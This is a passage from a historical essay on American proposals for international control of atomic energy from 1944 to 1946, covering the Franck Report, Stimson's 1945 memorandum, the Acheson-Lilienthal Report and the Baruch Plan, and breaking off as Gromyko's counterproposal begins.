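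Bohr had asked for early talks among allies, not for an announcement to the world. His ideas seem to have become garbled in other ways too. On 22 September Bush discussed them at the White House with Roosevelt and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) shows that he believed Bohr wanted to use the bomb as a threat against Germany and to have Britain and America control it after the war. The second idea was close to the opposite of what Bohr had written. Roosevelt was more disturbed about security, and wanted to know how Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court justice who had urged him to see Bohr, knew about the project.

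Roosevelt and Churchill's refusal looks more like a choice about power after the war than a precaution for winning it. There was a respectable case for secrecy in 1944, because Germany was still fighting and each additional government that knew the secret made a leak to Berlin more likely. But the two leaders singled out the Russians in their note, and the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* describes Churchill as hoping that an Anglo-American monopoly would secure the peace after the war. Bush also reported to Conant on 23 September that he and Groves saw little risk of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret matters.

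### The advice that Roosevelt never read

Roosevelt did not show the Hyde Park note to any of his advisers. After his death, American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* is the covering letter for the photograph of the note that Churchill sent to Stimson by air.

Bush nevertheless guessed the policy from what the president said. On 25 September 1944 he told Stimson that Roosevelt evidently thought he and Churchill could keep the bomb to themselves and so "control the peace of the world". In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), written that day, Bush recorded his fear that this would drive Russia to extraordinary secret efforts and perhaps lead to a clash twenty years later. Stimson largely agreed but doubted that anyone could hold the president's attention long enough to examine the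 subject thoroughly. He accepted Bush's offer to draft something with Conant.

The two scientists delivered their memorandum on 30 September. Besides their forecast of how soon other countries could catch up, it raised the possibility of hydrogen bombs and a global arms race, according to Burr's summary in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005). They proposed that all countries exchange scientific information freely while keeping manufacturing and military details secret. They also proposed giving an international organisation unimpeded access to atomic laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities everywhere.

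Bush and Conant proposed that the United States disclose science that foreign physicists would probably work out for themselves, in return for inspections that would reveal whether anyone was building a bomb. The proposal's weakness was that a closed society would give up more than an open one by admitting inspectors. Roosevelt never had to consider the proposal because neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded it to him.

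### The Franck Report on trust

By June 1945 the question was how to reveal the bomb. A committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government a secret report on the bomb's political consequences. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) reasoned that every great power, Russia included, would dread atomic war, so "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent an effective treaty.

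The Franck Report argued that the first use of the bomb would affect any later negotiation. If the United States secretly built such an indiscriminate weapon and released it without warning, other countries would find it hard to believe that it wanted to abolish such weapons. The report suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island to representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. America could then say that it had the weapon, had not used it, and was ready to renounce it.

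The committee wrote that any agreement needed real controls, because no nation could stake its existence on other nations' signatures. The simplest control was to ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could separate bomb material on a large scale, though this would also rule out atomic power. If countries trusted each other more, they could produce uranium without limit while inspectors tracked every pound mined. Governments would have to treat any attempt to obstruct the inspectors as a renunciation of the treaty.

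Franck and his colleagues also wrote that if control was unlikely, the United States might do better to postpone even a demonstration of the bomb, because rivals would then enter the arms race reluctantly and without knowing that the bomb worked. They acknowledged that other nations might grow more distrustful when they learned of secret development. Their case for openness therefore depended on a reasonable chance of agreement, and a government with Churchill's view of Russia could accept most of their premises and still tell the Soviets nothing.

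Later that month, at the urging of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others, Stimson's advisory committee on the bomb recommended telling the Soviets that the United States was working on it and expected to use it against Japan. The committee suggested that Truman might also mention future talks. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusually destructive force, but said nothing about talks.

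### Stimson changes his mind

Stimson himself had been thinking of the bomb as a bargaining advantage. In May 1945, according to Burr, he told a colleague that the United States held a "royal straight flush" in dealing with Moscow. At Potsdam, the repression he saw under Russian rule in Germany disturbed him. In *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*, which he gave Truman on 21 July, he argued that no world organisation could control atomic energy effectively if one of its dominant members was a secret-police state. He thought the United States should disclose little and consider how to use its head start to bring freedom to Russia. He warned Truman that these were not his matured opinions, but Truman said he agreed with them.

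Less than two months later, Stimson dropped the condition. He gave his reasons in the letter he sent with his memorandum of 11 September. He still cared about liberty in Russia, but he had concluded that the bomb could not serve as "a direct lever to produce the change". He thought the Soviet government would resent such a demand so much that control of the bomb would become less likely. He expected freedom to come slowly there in any case and did not think the approach could wait for it. He believed closer relations over the bomb would do more to hasten it. These arguments are prudential, but they support the same policy as a duty not to coerce would.

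Stimson then set out what the United States might propose to the Russians after talking to the British:

- It would stop making and improving atomic bombs if Russia and Britain agreed to do likewise.
- It would impound its existing bombs if all three governments agreed that none would use one in war without the consent of the other two.
- The three countries would exchange the benefits of future commercial and humanitarian uses.

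He emphasised, "perhaps beyond all other considerations", that the United States had to make the proposal directly to Moscow, with British backing. He thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a group that included many small nations, and that loose debate at an international conference would put them off. France and China could join later, and the agreement could eventually become part of the United Nations system. He also wanted to approach the Russians before they heard a series of threats, or near threats, in the peace negotiations. If the Americans went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", he wrote, Soviet suspicion would grow.

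Stimson acknowledged that the Americans would be gambling on Soviet good faith and that Russia might start producing bombs a little sooner than otherwise. He judged this less serious than embittering relations permanently and losing the chance of an agreement that might last for ever. His long life had taught him, he said, that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". The better argument was that the monopoly would end anyway, so the United States was risking part of a temporary lead for an agreement that could outlast it.

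Yet Stimson probably understated the risk, because he said nothing about inspection. If the Americans stopped work and the Russians secretly carried on, the United States could lose its lead altogether. The Russians would also have taken a risk, because they would have had to stop before they had a single bomb, while the American bombs lay impounded, presumably on American soil, where the government could take them back. If the Soviet Union had held the monopoly and offered the same terms, the American government would surely have asked for more. Even so, Stimson proposed to give Moscow a say over the use of American bombs, which was a more serious outside check than anything else Washington considered that autumn. He did not propose to give a say to the small countries that an atomic war might also destroy.

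### The cabinet meeting of 21 September

Ten days later Truman asked Stimson to present his views to the cabinet. The Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) gives brief notes of what each person said. Stimson told them there was no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Six people simply agreed with him, including Patterson and Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. Three others wanted more study or a delay of six months.

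Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, led the opposition. He asked whether the United States would give everything and receive nothing, and recalled that the country had scrapped much of its navy and grown complacent until Japan attacked. The Attorney General, Tom Clark, wanted to "carry a big stick", and the Agriculture Secretary, Clinton Anderson, was inclined to keep the secret. James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, promised to send his views in writing.

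Vinson and Anderson mostly attacked something Stimson had not proposed. Truman pointed out during the meeting that he was thinking only of exchanging scientific, not industrial, knowledge. Papers Past's *Atomic Bomb*, a New Zealand press report, says the *New York Times* nevertheless reported that the cabinet had debated a plan by the Commerce Secretary, Henry Wallace, to reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia. In the notes, Wallace says only that nobody can restrain science and asks whether the country should follow "the line of bitterness" or the line of peace. Stimson was partly to blame for the confusion, since he had written of "sharing in the atomic weapon" in his letter. The notes record no discussion of Stimson's actual offer to stop production and impound the bombs.

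Truman then asked for written opinions. Patterson, in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, endorsed all of Stimson's offer and made clear that it did not include revealing how to build the weapon. Acheson added a safeguard that the offer lacked. According to an archive's summary of his memorandum, *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he recommended that both sides renounce further destructive development, with enough inspection for each to have confidence in the other. He warned that the Soviet Union might react badly to joint work with Britain and Canada. He also thought that the first approach would need to disclose little that was not already public.

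The other cabinet replies differed widely. Forrestal urged the president to wait or, failing that, to put the question to the UN Security Council (pages 67-68 of the same files). Clark opposed sharing information with Russia and wanted Congress to take up the issue (pages 56-57). The Interior Secretary regretted that the government had not approached friendly nations immediately after using the bomb, and proposed that scientists from the three main allies meet to explore inspection (pages 65-66).

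Truman's message to Congress on 3 October departed from Stimson's order by putting talks with Britain and Canada before talks with other nations. Byrnes objected even to this, having begged Stimson not to recommend any mention of international talks. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), Byrnes said on 10 October that the government must first see whether it could "work out a decent peace". Forrestal asked whether they were going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper".

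Byrnes made a better objection two weeks later. Oppenheimer had told him that the government should have approached Stalin a month earlier. Byrnes replied that American representatives could hardly get around in Romania and Bulgaria, and asked whether inspectors could move freely in Russia. The minutes of 23 October record that Oppenheimer finally admitted the situation was "pretty bad". At the same meeting, Patterson described Stimson's memorandum as providing for a "right of visitation", which Stimson had not mentioned. Byrnes's objection was a strong reason not to disarm before inspection worked, but it did little to justify not asking Moscow what inspection it would accept.

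### Bush's stages and the bars of bomb material

In early November, with the British and Canadian prime ministers about to arrive, Bush sent Byrnes a plan that tried to deal with this difficulty by starting small. Zaidi and Dafoe describe it as the first proposal to set out stages at the end of which the United States would give up its atomic weapons:

1. A UN agency would spread scientific information, and scientists would have free access to basic research in every country.
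2. The UN would set up an inspection system while countries gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants. The most practical and secret know-how would come last, for commercial use only.
3. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

The first stage would have required the Americans to give up very little and tested whether the Soviet government would admit foreign scientists at all. If it refused, the Americans could stop with their bombs and manufacturing secrets intact. This order of stages looked less attractive to the Soviet government, which would have to act first. Byrnes took a version of the plan to Moscow in December, after deciding that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. State Department officials had loosened that version so that one stage could begin before the previous one was complete.

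In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves also tentatively suggested that the United States keep producing bomb material but announce, at a suitable point in the talks, that it would not assemble the material into bombs. It would store the metal in bars for future power stations, and inspectors could check this once a workable international inspection system existed. Bush and Groves called this "a partial proof of our good will", because a country that stored its material this way could not use it in a sudden attack. The only drawback they saw was that the Americans would need time to prepare before they could turn the bars into bombs.

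The delay was a small disadvantage in 1945, when no other country had an atomic bomb to use in a surprise attack, though it could have mattered if the Soviet army had moved in Europe. Groves's willingness to accept it is striking, because he expected the monopoly to last twenty years. But the suggestion covered material still to come, not the bombs already built, and the government could have reversed the policy at any time.

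The announcement would also have proved little by itself. A step is good evidence of peaceful intentions only if a government planning an attack would be unwilling to take it, and such a government could easily lie about metal bars. Letting someone count the bars would have made the promise much more convincing, but Bush and Groves postponed that until a general inspection system was working, which might never happen. The Americans could have invited observers at once, but a count would have revealed roughly how many bombs they could make. With so few bombs in stock, they may have preferred to keep that from Moscow.

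### What Moscow already knew

Telling Moscow in 1944 that the bomb project existed would have revealed little, except perhaps how seriously Roosevelt took it, because the Soviets already knew of the project through espionage. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they had known since 1942, and Bohr was aware that they knew. When Truman spoke to Stalin at Potsdam, Stalin had already learned of the bomb from his spies. Truman did not realise this, although Groves had reported Soviet attempts at spying that April.

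Meanwhile, Stalin could see that his allies were building a decisive weapon and hiding it from him. The concealment was still doing Roosevelt and Churchill political damage after it had lost much of its military benefit. They could not have been sure of that at the time, so it is unfair to judge them as if they had read the Soviet files. But Bohr could argue for an early approach without seeing those files, because he expected the Russians to catch up whatever the Americans hid. On that assumption, telling them privately would do more good the earlier it happened.

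Disclosure might still have earned little good will, because a suspicious Soviet government could have concluded that the Americans were admitting only what they knew the Soviets had already discovered. An offer such as Stimson's would have been harder to dismiss, because it included a say over when the United States used its bombs, which, unlike a reactor design, spies could not obtain. The case for early disclosure is strongest for the months between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the first use of the bomb, when a leak could no longer help Germany. The Americans could then have told the Soviet government that the weapon existed and that they wanted to discuss its control, without revealing any manufacturing secrets.

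## The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946

By the end of 1945 the American government had promised to seek international control of atomic energy but had no plan for it. On 7 January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Acheson to study the safeguards "necessary to protect this Government" in the coming UN talks. The other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. They concluded at their first meeting that they could not judge safeguards without a plan for control, and that the UNAEC would expect the American delegate to bring one.

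The committee gave the work to a board of five consultants who could spend nearly all their time on it. The chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Oppenheimer was the only physicist. The other three were company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry Winne of General Electric. They toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, consulted scientists and geologists, and met almost continuously from 25 February.

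In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the official title of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recalled that they had started with very different views. They had expected only to list several options with their strengths and weaknesses, but after about a month they agreed on one. They discussed two drafts with Acheson's committee before signing the final text, which they called "a place to begin", on 16 March. The State Department published it on 28 March as a basis for discussion, not as American policy.

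### Why the board gave up on inspection

The board started with, but later abandoned, an approach that many people wanted in 1945. Under it, nations would ban the bomb, keep atomic energy for peaceful uses, and let inspectors catch anyone who cheated.

Inspection is technically difficult because peaceful and military programmes share most of their steps. A reactor that produces heat for a power station can also produce plutonium. If a treaty allowed countries to run such reactors, finding one would not show a violation. Inspectors would have to work out whether anyone was diverting the plutonium or planned to, and they would face the same problem at every mine, refinery and plant on every route to a bomb. They would also need to know as much as the operators, since they would struggle to recognise a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them.

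The board cited an estimate that inspecting a single plant of the kind that pumped uranium gas through membranes would take 300 people. They would check meters and accounts, question employees of any rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The board thought Americans would find such inspection as obnoxious as anyone else. It also doubted that able scientists would take jobs looking for other people's bad faith, and it compared the likely recruits to the agents who had enforced Prohibition.

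The board considered rivalry between nations the fatal problem. Two governments might sign a ban in good faith while each runs its own reactors. Each would know that the other could quickly turn to making bombs, and that suspicion would give both a reason to prepare in secret. More inspectors would not remove that reason. The board saw that this commitment problem would be much worse if the governments owned the plants.

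Later experience gave less support to the argument about recruits. Leneice Wu observed in *The Baruch Plan*, her 1972 study for Congress, that the International Atomic Energy Agency checked civil nuclear plants with professional inspectors rather than the researchers the board had in mind.

Acheson's committee had its own doubts about the draft. Conant and Groves thought the consultants had played down inspection too much, and Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. Lilienthal readily made changes, though Wu found that the general tone stayed negative. McCloy suggested that the plan might open up Soviet society. Acheson discouraged this idea because he did not think an atomic agreement could settle the basic quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union. Stimson had reached much the same conclusion the previous September.

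### How ownership would expose cheating

The board proposed to take the dangerous activities away from nations and their citizens and give them to a new body, the Atomic Development Authority. States would create it by treaty as an agency of the United Nations, with staff from many countries. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and build and operate the plants that made bomb material.

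This would make cheating much easier to recognise. Under a simple ban, an inspector who found a uranium mine would still have to establish what the uranium was for. If the Authority existed, any uranium mine it did not run would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose, so other governments would not have to wait for proof that the ore was going into bombs. The board called such a mine a "red light". A national plutonium reactor or separation plant would be an equally plain warning, as would any interference with the Authority's own plants. A government could therefore no longer build the first half of a bomb programme openly by describing it as a power programme.

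The Authority would also have to search for hidden mines, since owning the known ones would not reveal them. Its geologists would survey the world continually and would know better than any government where ore was likely to be. Its engineers would visit national laboratories and power plants, both to help and to inspect. They would learn where large amounts of electricity were going, which could help them find separation plants because these used so much. The board also argued that a secret programme large enough to be worth the risk would need mines, refineries, plants and a weapons factory, and that no government could hide all of them. Wu noted that the board gave little thought to a black market in bomb material, which would let a buyer bypass the mines and plants that the Authority was watching.

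If the staff suspected a place they had no right to enter, they could take their evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government to let them in. Barnard and colleagues admitted that this procedure raised many questions. The most obvious is what would happen if the government refused, though a refusal would at least have given other states another warning.

The Authority would also have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives, even though it was intended to rid the world of them. Nobody in 1946 knew what kinds of bomb might be possible, and the board thought that an agency that fell behind would fail to recognise new dangers. But an international staff would learn to design bombs and could take that knowledge home. The board would presumably have replied that governments would otherwise do the same research in secret.

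### Uranium and thorium

Control through ownership works only if every bomb programme needs something scarce. The board was confident that uranium met this condition. Thorium cannot keep a chain reaction going by itself, but a country that diverted a fairly substantial amount of uranium could use it to turn thorium into an explosive, so the board wanted the Authority to control both metals. Both are widespread, but the board understood from geologists that rich deposits form only under special conditions, which would limit the area to survey.

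The board dismissed talk of extracting atomic energy from common materials such as clay, and expected its assumptions to hold for a decade or two. It also wrote that nobody would be able to reproduce the sun's fusion of light nuclei on earth for the foreseeable future. The United States exploded a hydrogen device six years later, but the device needed an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, so uranium remained indispensable and the case for controlling it still held.

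The report's proposals for controlling uranium ore were more open to objection. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's delegation, did not believe that anyone could manage all the sources of ore as the board proposed. A mining executive warned Baruch that international managers would disrupt wages and have great difficulty with a workforce of many nationalities. John Hancock, another member of the delegation, argued that a country would refuse to hand over its mines if uranium was only a by-product of something its economy depended on. He preferred more inspection. Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard, and the two men did not pursue the disagreement further.

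Prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946, and in retrospect Wu thought these discoveries mattered more than the experts' disagreement. The board had allowed for new finds by giving the Authority a right to return to any region as knowledge improved. But it had hoped that the need for access would shrink as geologists ruled areas out, and the discoveries made that much less likely.

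### Dangerous and safe activities

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* opposed giving the Authority a complete international monopoly. Its chapter on the division of labour predicted that such a monopoly would be hard to live under and might lose public support. The report called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could solve with small alterations, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium, and turning that into a weapon. Work could count as safe if it involved too little material for a bomb, or material that had been denatured (spoiled for use in bombs).

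| Activity | Who would do it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Authority only | |
| Separating uranium-235 | Authority only | |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Authority only | |
| Research on atomic explosives | Authority only | |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | No limits on grounds of safety |
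| Running small research reactors | States and private bodies | Licence, low power, denatured fuel |
| Running power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts | States and private bodies | Licence, denatured fuel, supervision of design and operation |

The board expected this line to move as knowledge advanced, and wanted the Authority to keep re-examining it. The board admitted that it would be hard to write rules for taking an activity back from national control once it was found to be dangerous.

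Under the licensing scheme, the Authority would always own the fuel and would lease it to governments, which could pass it on to their universities and companies. A country that wanted a research reactor would submit the design, receive advice and a licence, and accept visits from the Authority's scientists. A power reactor would need more care, because fresh uranium or thorium inside it would turn into new bomb material. The design would have to leave no room for either, perhaps by using a fixed structure of iron or lead. A government that diverted the fuel would still have to shut the reactor down, remove the radioactive waste and the denaturant, and build a weapons factory. The board estimated that making a small number of bombs from one reactor this way would take two or three years.

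Dangerous reactors would supply the fuel for safe ones and also give off useful heat. The board calculated that the Authority's dangerous reactors would produce about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from safe ones, so roughly half the world's atomic power would come from an international monopoly. The Authority could deliver the electricity or steam to the host country at the plant. The board suggested that countries might bid for the safe power stations. Those with little coal, oil or water power would offer more, so the fuel would go where it saved the most, though a poor country might be outbid.

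These arrangements are a fairly detailed proposal for benefit sharing. The board also had a security reason for them. It thought that an agency offering medicine, research and atomic power would attract better people than a police force would, and that better people would notice more.

### What would happen if a state seized a plant

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* conceded that a UN guard at one of the Authority's plants would be little more than a token against the host country's army. The plants would be protected instead by a strategic balance. The treaty would spread plants and stocks among countries so that no state gained a large advantage if the system collapsed.

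The board wrote that while all the plants were in the United States, other countries could find no security except in America's "own peaceful purposes" or in secret programmes of their own. They would feel safer only once the Authority was running similar plants inside their borders too. This reasoning is close to Pettit's complaint about the kind master, and it is remarkable in a document that the American government published.

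Suppose that the system is in full operation and a government sends soldiers into the plutonium plant on its territory. The board's reasoning implies the following sequence:

1. **What others see:** the Authority loses control of the plant, and every government learns of it at once. The seizure has no innocent explanation, so nobody needs to investigate the motive.
2. **How much time they have:** the aggressor has machinery and some material, but not an arsenal. The board thought it would need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to have an important influence on a war.
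3. **What they can do:** other governments, alone or together, can prepare their defences and take countermeasures. Those with plants on their own soil can take them over and start making bombs as well.

A government that foresaw this would expect to gain little from the seizure. The plan therefore relied on deterrence without bombs, since each major power would know that the others could build them about as fast as it could.

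The year of warning depended on the Authority making its plants hard to convert, keeping its stocks small, and keeping as much of the material as possible denatured or too dilute for bombs. Secret preparation would shorten the warning, as Baruch later pointed out. The other governments would also have to agree quickly on what to do, and the board did not say who would decide. Countries without a plant would have to rely on friendly countries that had one.

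American critics could object that the balance required the Authority to build a plutonium plant in the Soviet Union, which did not yet have one. The best reply is that Stalin would probably get one within five to twenty years anyway, with no foreign engineers working inside it.

### Denaturing and the correction of 9 April

Denaturing a bomb material means mixing it with another isotope, a form of the same element with a different weight. The mixture is a much worse explosive but is still useful in a reactor. Adding ordinary uranium to uranium-235, for example, denatures it. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate isotopes, so a government that wanted the explosive back would need a smaller version of the plants at Oak Ridge.

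The board stated that no known method could make effective bombs from denatured material without first removing the denaturant, but added that later discoveries might change this. Public discussion soon overlooked these qualifications, and Groves convened leading project scientists to explain how much safety denaturing could provide. Twelve of them signed a statement, which the State Department released on 9 April as a supplement to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Two of the board's five consultants, Oppenheimer and Thomas, signed this correction to their own work.

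The scientists said that in some cases a country could still make a weapon from denatured material, though a far less effective one. They estimated that building a plant to remove the denaturant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If such a plant already existed, the delay might be only some months. They thought it unwise to count on even a year's delay from denaturing without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed. They still expected denaturing to help, and pointed out that the board had never proposed to rely on it alone.

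The correction weakens the board's account of a seizure more than the scientists acknowledged. The Authority would own separation plants and, to keep a strategic balance, would place comparable ones in the territory of each major power. A government that seized a separation plant and a stock of denatured uranium might have bombs in months. The other powers could seize the plants in their own territory, but they would have less time to agree on any other response.

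It also made the line between safe and dangerous activities harder to maintain. Research reactors would have remained fairly safe because they contained so little material. Power reactors contained more, and the board had relied on denaturing to justify leaving them in national hands. If denaturing did not work well enough, the Authority would have to run nearly all atomic power or inspect national plants much more closely, and the board had designed its plan to avoid both. Baruch told the UNAEC in June that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing. According to Wu, nobody had demonstrated the principle in practice as of 1972.

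### From the monopoly to the Authority

The consultants' first draft barely covered how the world would get from an American monopoly to an international one, except to require a survey of raw materials first. Acheson's committee insisted on a fuller account of the stages. Bush argued that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the United States weaker than the Soviet Union, because the Americans had sent most of their army home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviets had kept their large forces. Acheson saw the stages as a test, in which the Authority would move to the next stage only if every government had behaved properly so far. Groves wanted them spelled out so that Americans could see where they would stand if someone "suddenly doublecrossed them".

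According to Wu, the consultants had serious misgivings. They had no illusions about the Soviet government, but they thought it bad tactics to write distrust into the plan before the talks began. They also feared that other countries would see the result as an American plan. They wrote the chapter because somebody else would do it if they refused.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* separated the steps that had to come in a certain order from those that governments could arrange as they liked. The plan itself fixed very little of the order. The Authority had to begin by finding out where the world's uranium and thorium were and bringing them under control. It should also set up laboratories early, allow the use of tracers and small reactors, and start planning for stocks and new plants. It might need to keep interim accounts of what the American plants were producing.

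Putting raw materials first was technically sound, because if countries could mine and hide uranium before the Authority knew where the deposits were, its later control of the plants would be much less useful.

The board left nearly every important American concession to negotiation. The United States would eventually have to close or transfer every physical part of its monopoly, from the ore to the finished bombs, or see it matched elsewhere. The board wrote that this loss could not be "indefinitely postponed", but it proposed no dates. Acheson's committee was more guarded in its covering letter. It said the plan would require the United States to stop making bombs at some stage, but would not require this as soon as the plan was proposed or the Authority opened. The American government would decide when to stop, under its own constitutional procedures and in the light of the world situation.

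During the first stage, the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign geologists and give up control of its uranium while the United States could go on making bombs. The United States would also have to open its territory and mines and share scientific information, but it would still have its arsenal. Soviet delegates soon objected to this arrangement.

The consultants maintained that the timing of these steps might decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. Yet timing could affect both. A government that feared the process would stop halfway, with its rival still armed, would have a reason to hide some ore at the start. That would make the surveys less reliable, and every later stage depended on them.

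### What the United States would disclose, and when

The covering letter set out at least four steps by which the United States would release its secrets:

1. **During the negotiations:** delegates, and the legislatures that had to approve a treaty, would receive the information they needed to judge whether the proposals would work.
2. **When governments set up the Authority:** it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge, but not manufacturing know-how or the design of the bomb.
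3. **When the Authority was ready to run plants:** it would receive the industrial technology and know-how for that work.
4. **At the last stage:** it would learn how to construct a bomb, once it was ready to take over research on explosives.

Like the board, the committee thought that the first step might save a rival as much as a year, but only if the rival could otherwise build atomic weapons within five years.

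Even this risk was smaller than it looked. In December 1945 seven project scientists had sorted America's atomic secrets into those the government should release at once, those it should release eventually for its own long-term security, and those it should keep unless effective international control existed. The consultants compared this list with what the UN delegates would need. Some of that information was already public, and the scientists had recommended releasing the rest, either immediately or eventually.

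The board held that these early disclosures should tell delegates enough "to recognize that no relevant or significant matters have been withheld". Byrnes had pointed out that nothing in the UN resolution compelled the United States to provide information. The board answered that without this information the UNAEC could not begin its task, and that if the Americans were too cautious later, the Authority might never come into being. The board accepted a much fuller duty to disclose than Truman had in October, when he promised to discuss anything except how to make the weapon.

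### An offer of equality without a date

The consultants promised American readers that the United States would stay ahead if the plan broke down midway. The know-how and the plants would still be there, so the country's position would be favourable throughout the transition and would depend less and less on secrecy. One of their requirements for any plan was that its collapse should leave "any nation such as the United States" relatively secure. Other nations would get comparable protection only when the strategic balance was complete. For a Soviet reader, this meant that his country would be behind if the Americans stopped before then.

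At the end of the process, though, the United States would have no special position. No nation would legally own atomic weapons, bomb material or the plants to make it. The board presented this as good for Americans as well as for everyone else, because the monopoly could not last. It added that the United States might be at a disadvantage in a world with many atomic powers, since its political institutions and reluctance to strike first left it exposed to surprise attack. Because the offer served American interests, a rival had more reason to believe it than one that rested on generosity.

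If fair terms are those the United States would have accepted in the Soviet Union's place, the system the report proposed was fair, but the transition to it was doubtful. It is hard to imagine Congress letting foreign geologists take charge of the uranium in Colorado while the Soviet Union went on making bombs for as long as it thought wise. The consultants had a good reason not to set a date for ending American bomb production, because a fixed deadline would have bound the United States even if other countries had blocked the surveys. But they could have tied the halt to a condition. They themselves suggested that the treaty might require the Authority to certify that it controlled raw materials before it took on certain other functions. The same certificate could have obliged the United States to stop making bombs, but neither the board nor Acheson's committee proposed that.

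The report also left open what would happen to a violator. The board thought that a UN organ, "perhaps the Security Council itself", might oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee federal agencies. It did not discuss the Council's veto, which was the subject of Baruch's main change to the plan.

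## The Baruch Plan and the Soviet counterproposal

In mid-March 1946, as Acheson's committee was finishing its work, Truman asked Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch was seventy-five and had advised presidents of both parties. Truman chose him largely for his standing in Congress. Many members opposed releasing atomic information, and the Senate would have to approve any treaty. According to Wu, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to have Baruch confirmed without a hearing once he had given written assurances that the United States would make no treaty or disclosures without safeguards, and no agreement of any kind without the consent of Congress.

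These assurances made the Senate more likely to approve whatever Baruch negotiated, but left him less to offer Moscow. Baruch also had firm views, and he resented the publication of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* because he feared becoming a mere "messenger boy". Talks with Truman and Byrnes eventually satisfied him that his opinions would count. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's board declined to continue under him, partly so that they could speak out if they disagreed with him. John Hancock, one of Baruch's deputies, had not wanted the board to stay on because he thought scientists were too inflexible for diplomacy. The plan's designers met Baruch's delegation several times, but they no longer controlled the plan.

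### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept the Atomic Development Authority at the centre of the plan, but changed how it would control mines and what would happen to a state that broke the rules.

Lilienthal's board had wanted the Authority to own or lease uranium and thorium deposits, but Baruch proposed giving it "dominion" over them, a looser term. The form of control would depend on each deposit's geology and economics, so a government or company might keep running its own mine under the Authority's rules. An American memorandum from July, which Wu quotes, still gave the Authority "complete and absolute ownership" of the uranium and thorium the mines produced.

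The change made the plan easier for American business to accept, but it weakened the board's "red light". A mine run by someone other than the Authority would no longer by itself prove a violation, so inspectors would have to check each such mine for missing ore. Baruch kept the board's early survey of raw materials. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan*, he argued that nobody could plan fairly for mining and distribution until everyone knew where the deposits were.

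His larger change concerned punishment. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the earlier plan was silent on enforcement on purpose, to avoid terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted "an international law with teeth in it". The treaty would fix penalties in advance for five kinds of violation:

1. possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
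2. illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb;
3. seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
4. wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
5. setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or against its terms.

Baruch did not specify the penalties, but said they should be as serious as the nations wished and as immediate and certain as possible. He also suggested holding individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at the Nuremberg trials.

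Under the Baruch Plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch told the commission that he was concerned with the veto only in atomic matters. He argued that if a government seized one of the Authority's plants, the Council would have to act quickly, without a long debate and without letting the violator veto action.

### What the United States offered, and on what conditions

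Baruch opened by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He then promised three things on behalf of the United States:

- it would stop making atomic bombs;
- it would dispose of its existing bombs as the treaty directed;
- the Authority would have full information on how to produce atomic energy.

None of this would happen until an adequate system of control, including renouncing the bomb as a weapon, was working effectively and punishments for violations were in place. Baruch added that the offer was subject to American constitutional processes, so the Senate could still reject the treaty.

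Baruch did not say who would decide when control had become "adequate" and "effective". If the American government decided alone, it could keep its bombs for as long as it found fault with the system. If the Authority or a vote of the members decided, the government would be bound by an outside decision. Baruch partly addressed this by proposing that the Authority's charter either fix the stages or set out how to move from one to the next, but he left the details to the negotiations.

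### Gromyko's proposal

Five days later the Soviet delegate answered with a treaty of his own. Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, proposed that the ban come first. He went through its terms again two years later at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Each state would undertake:

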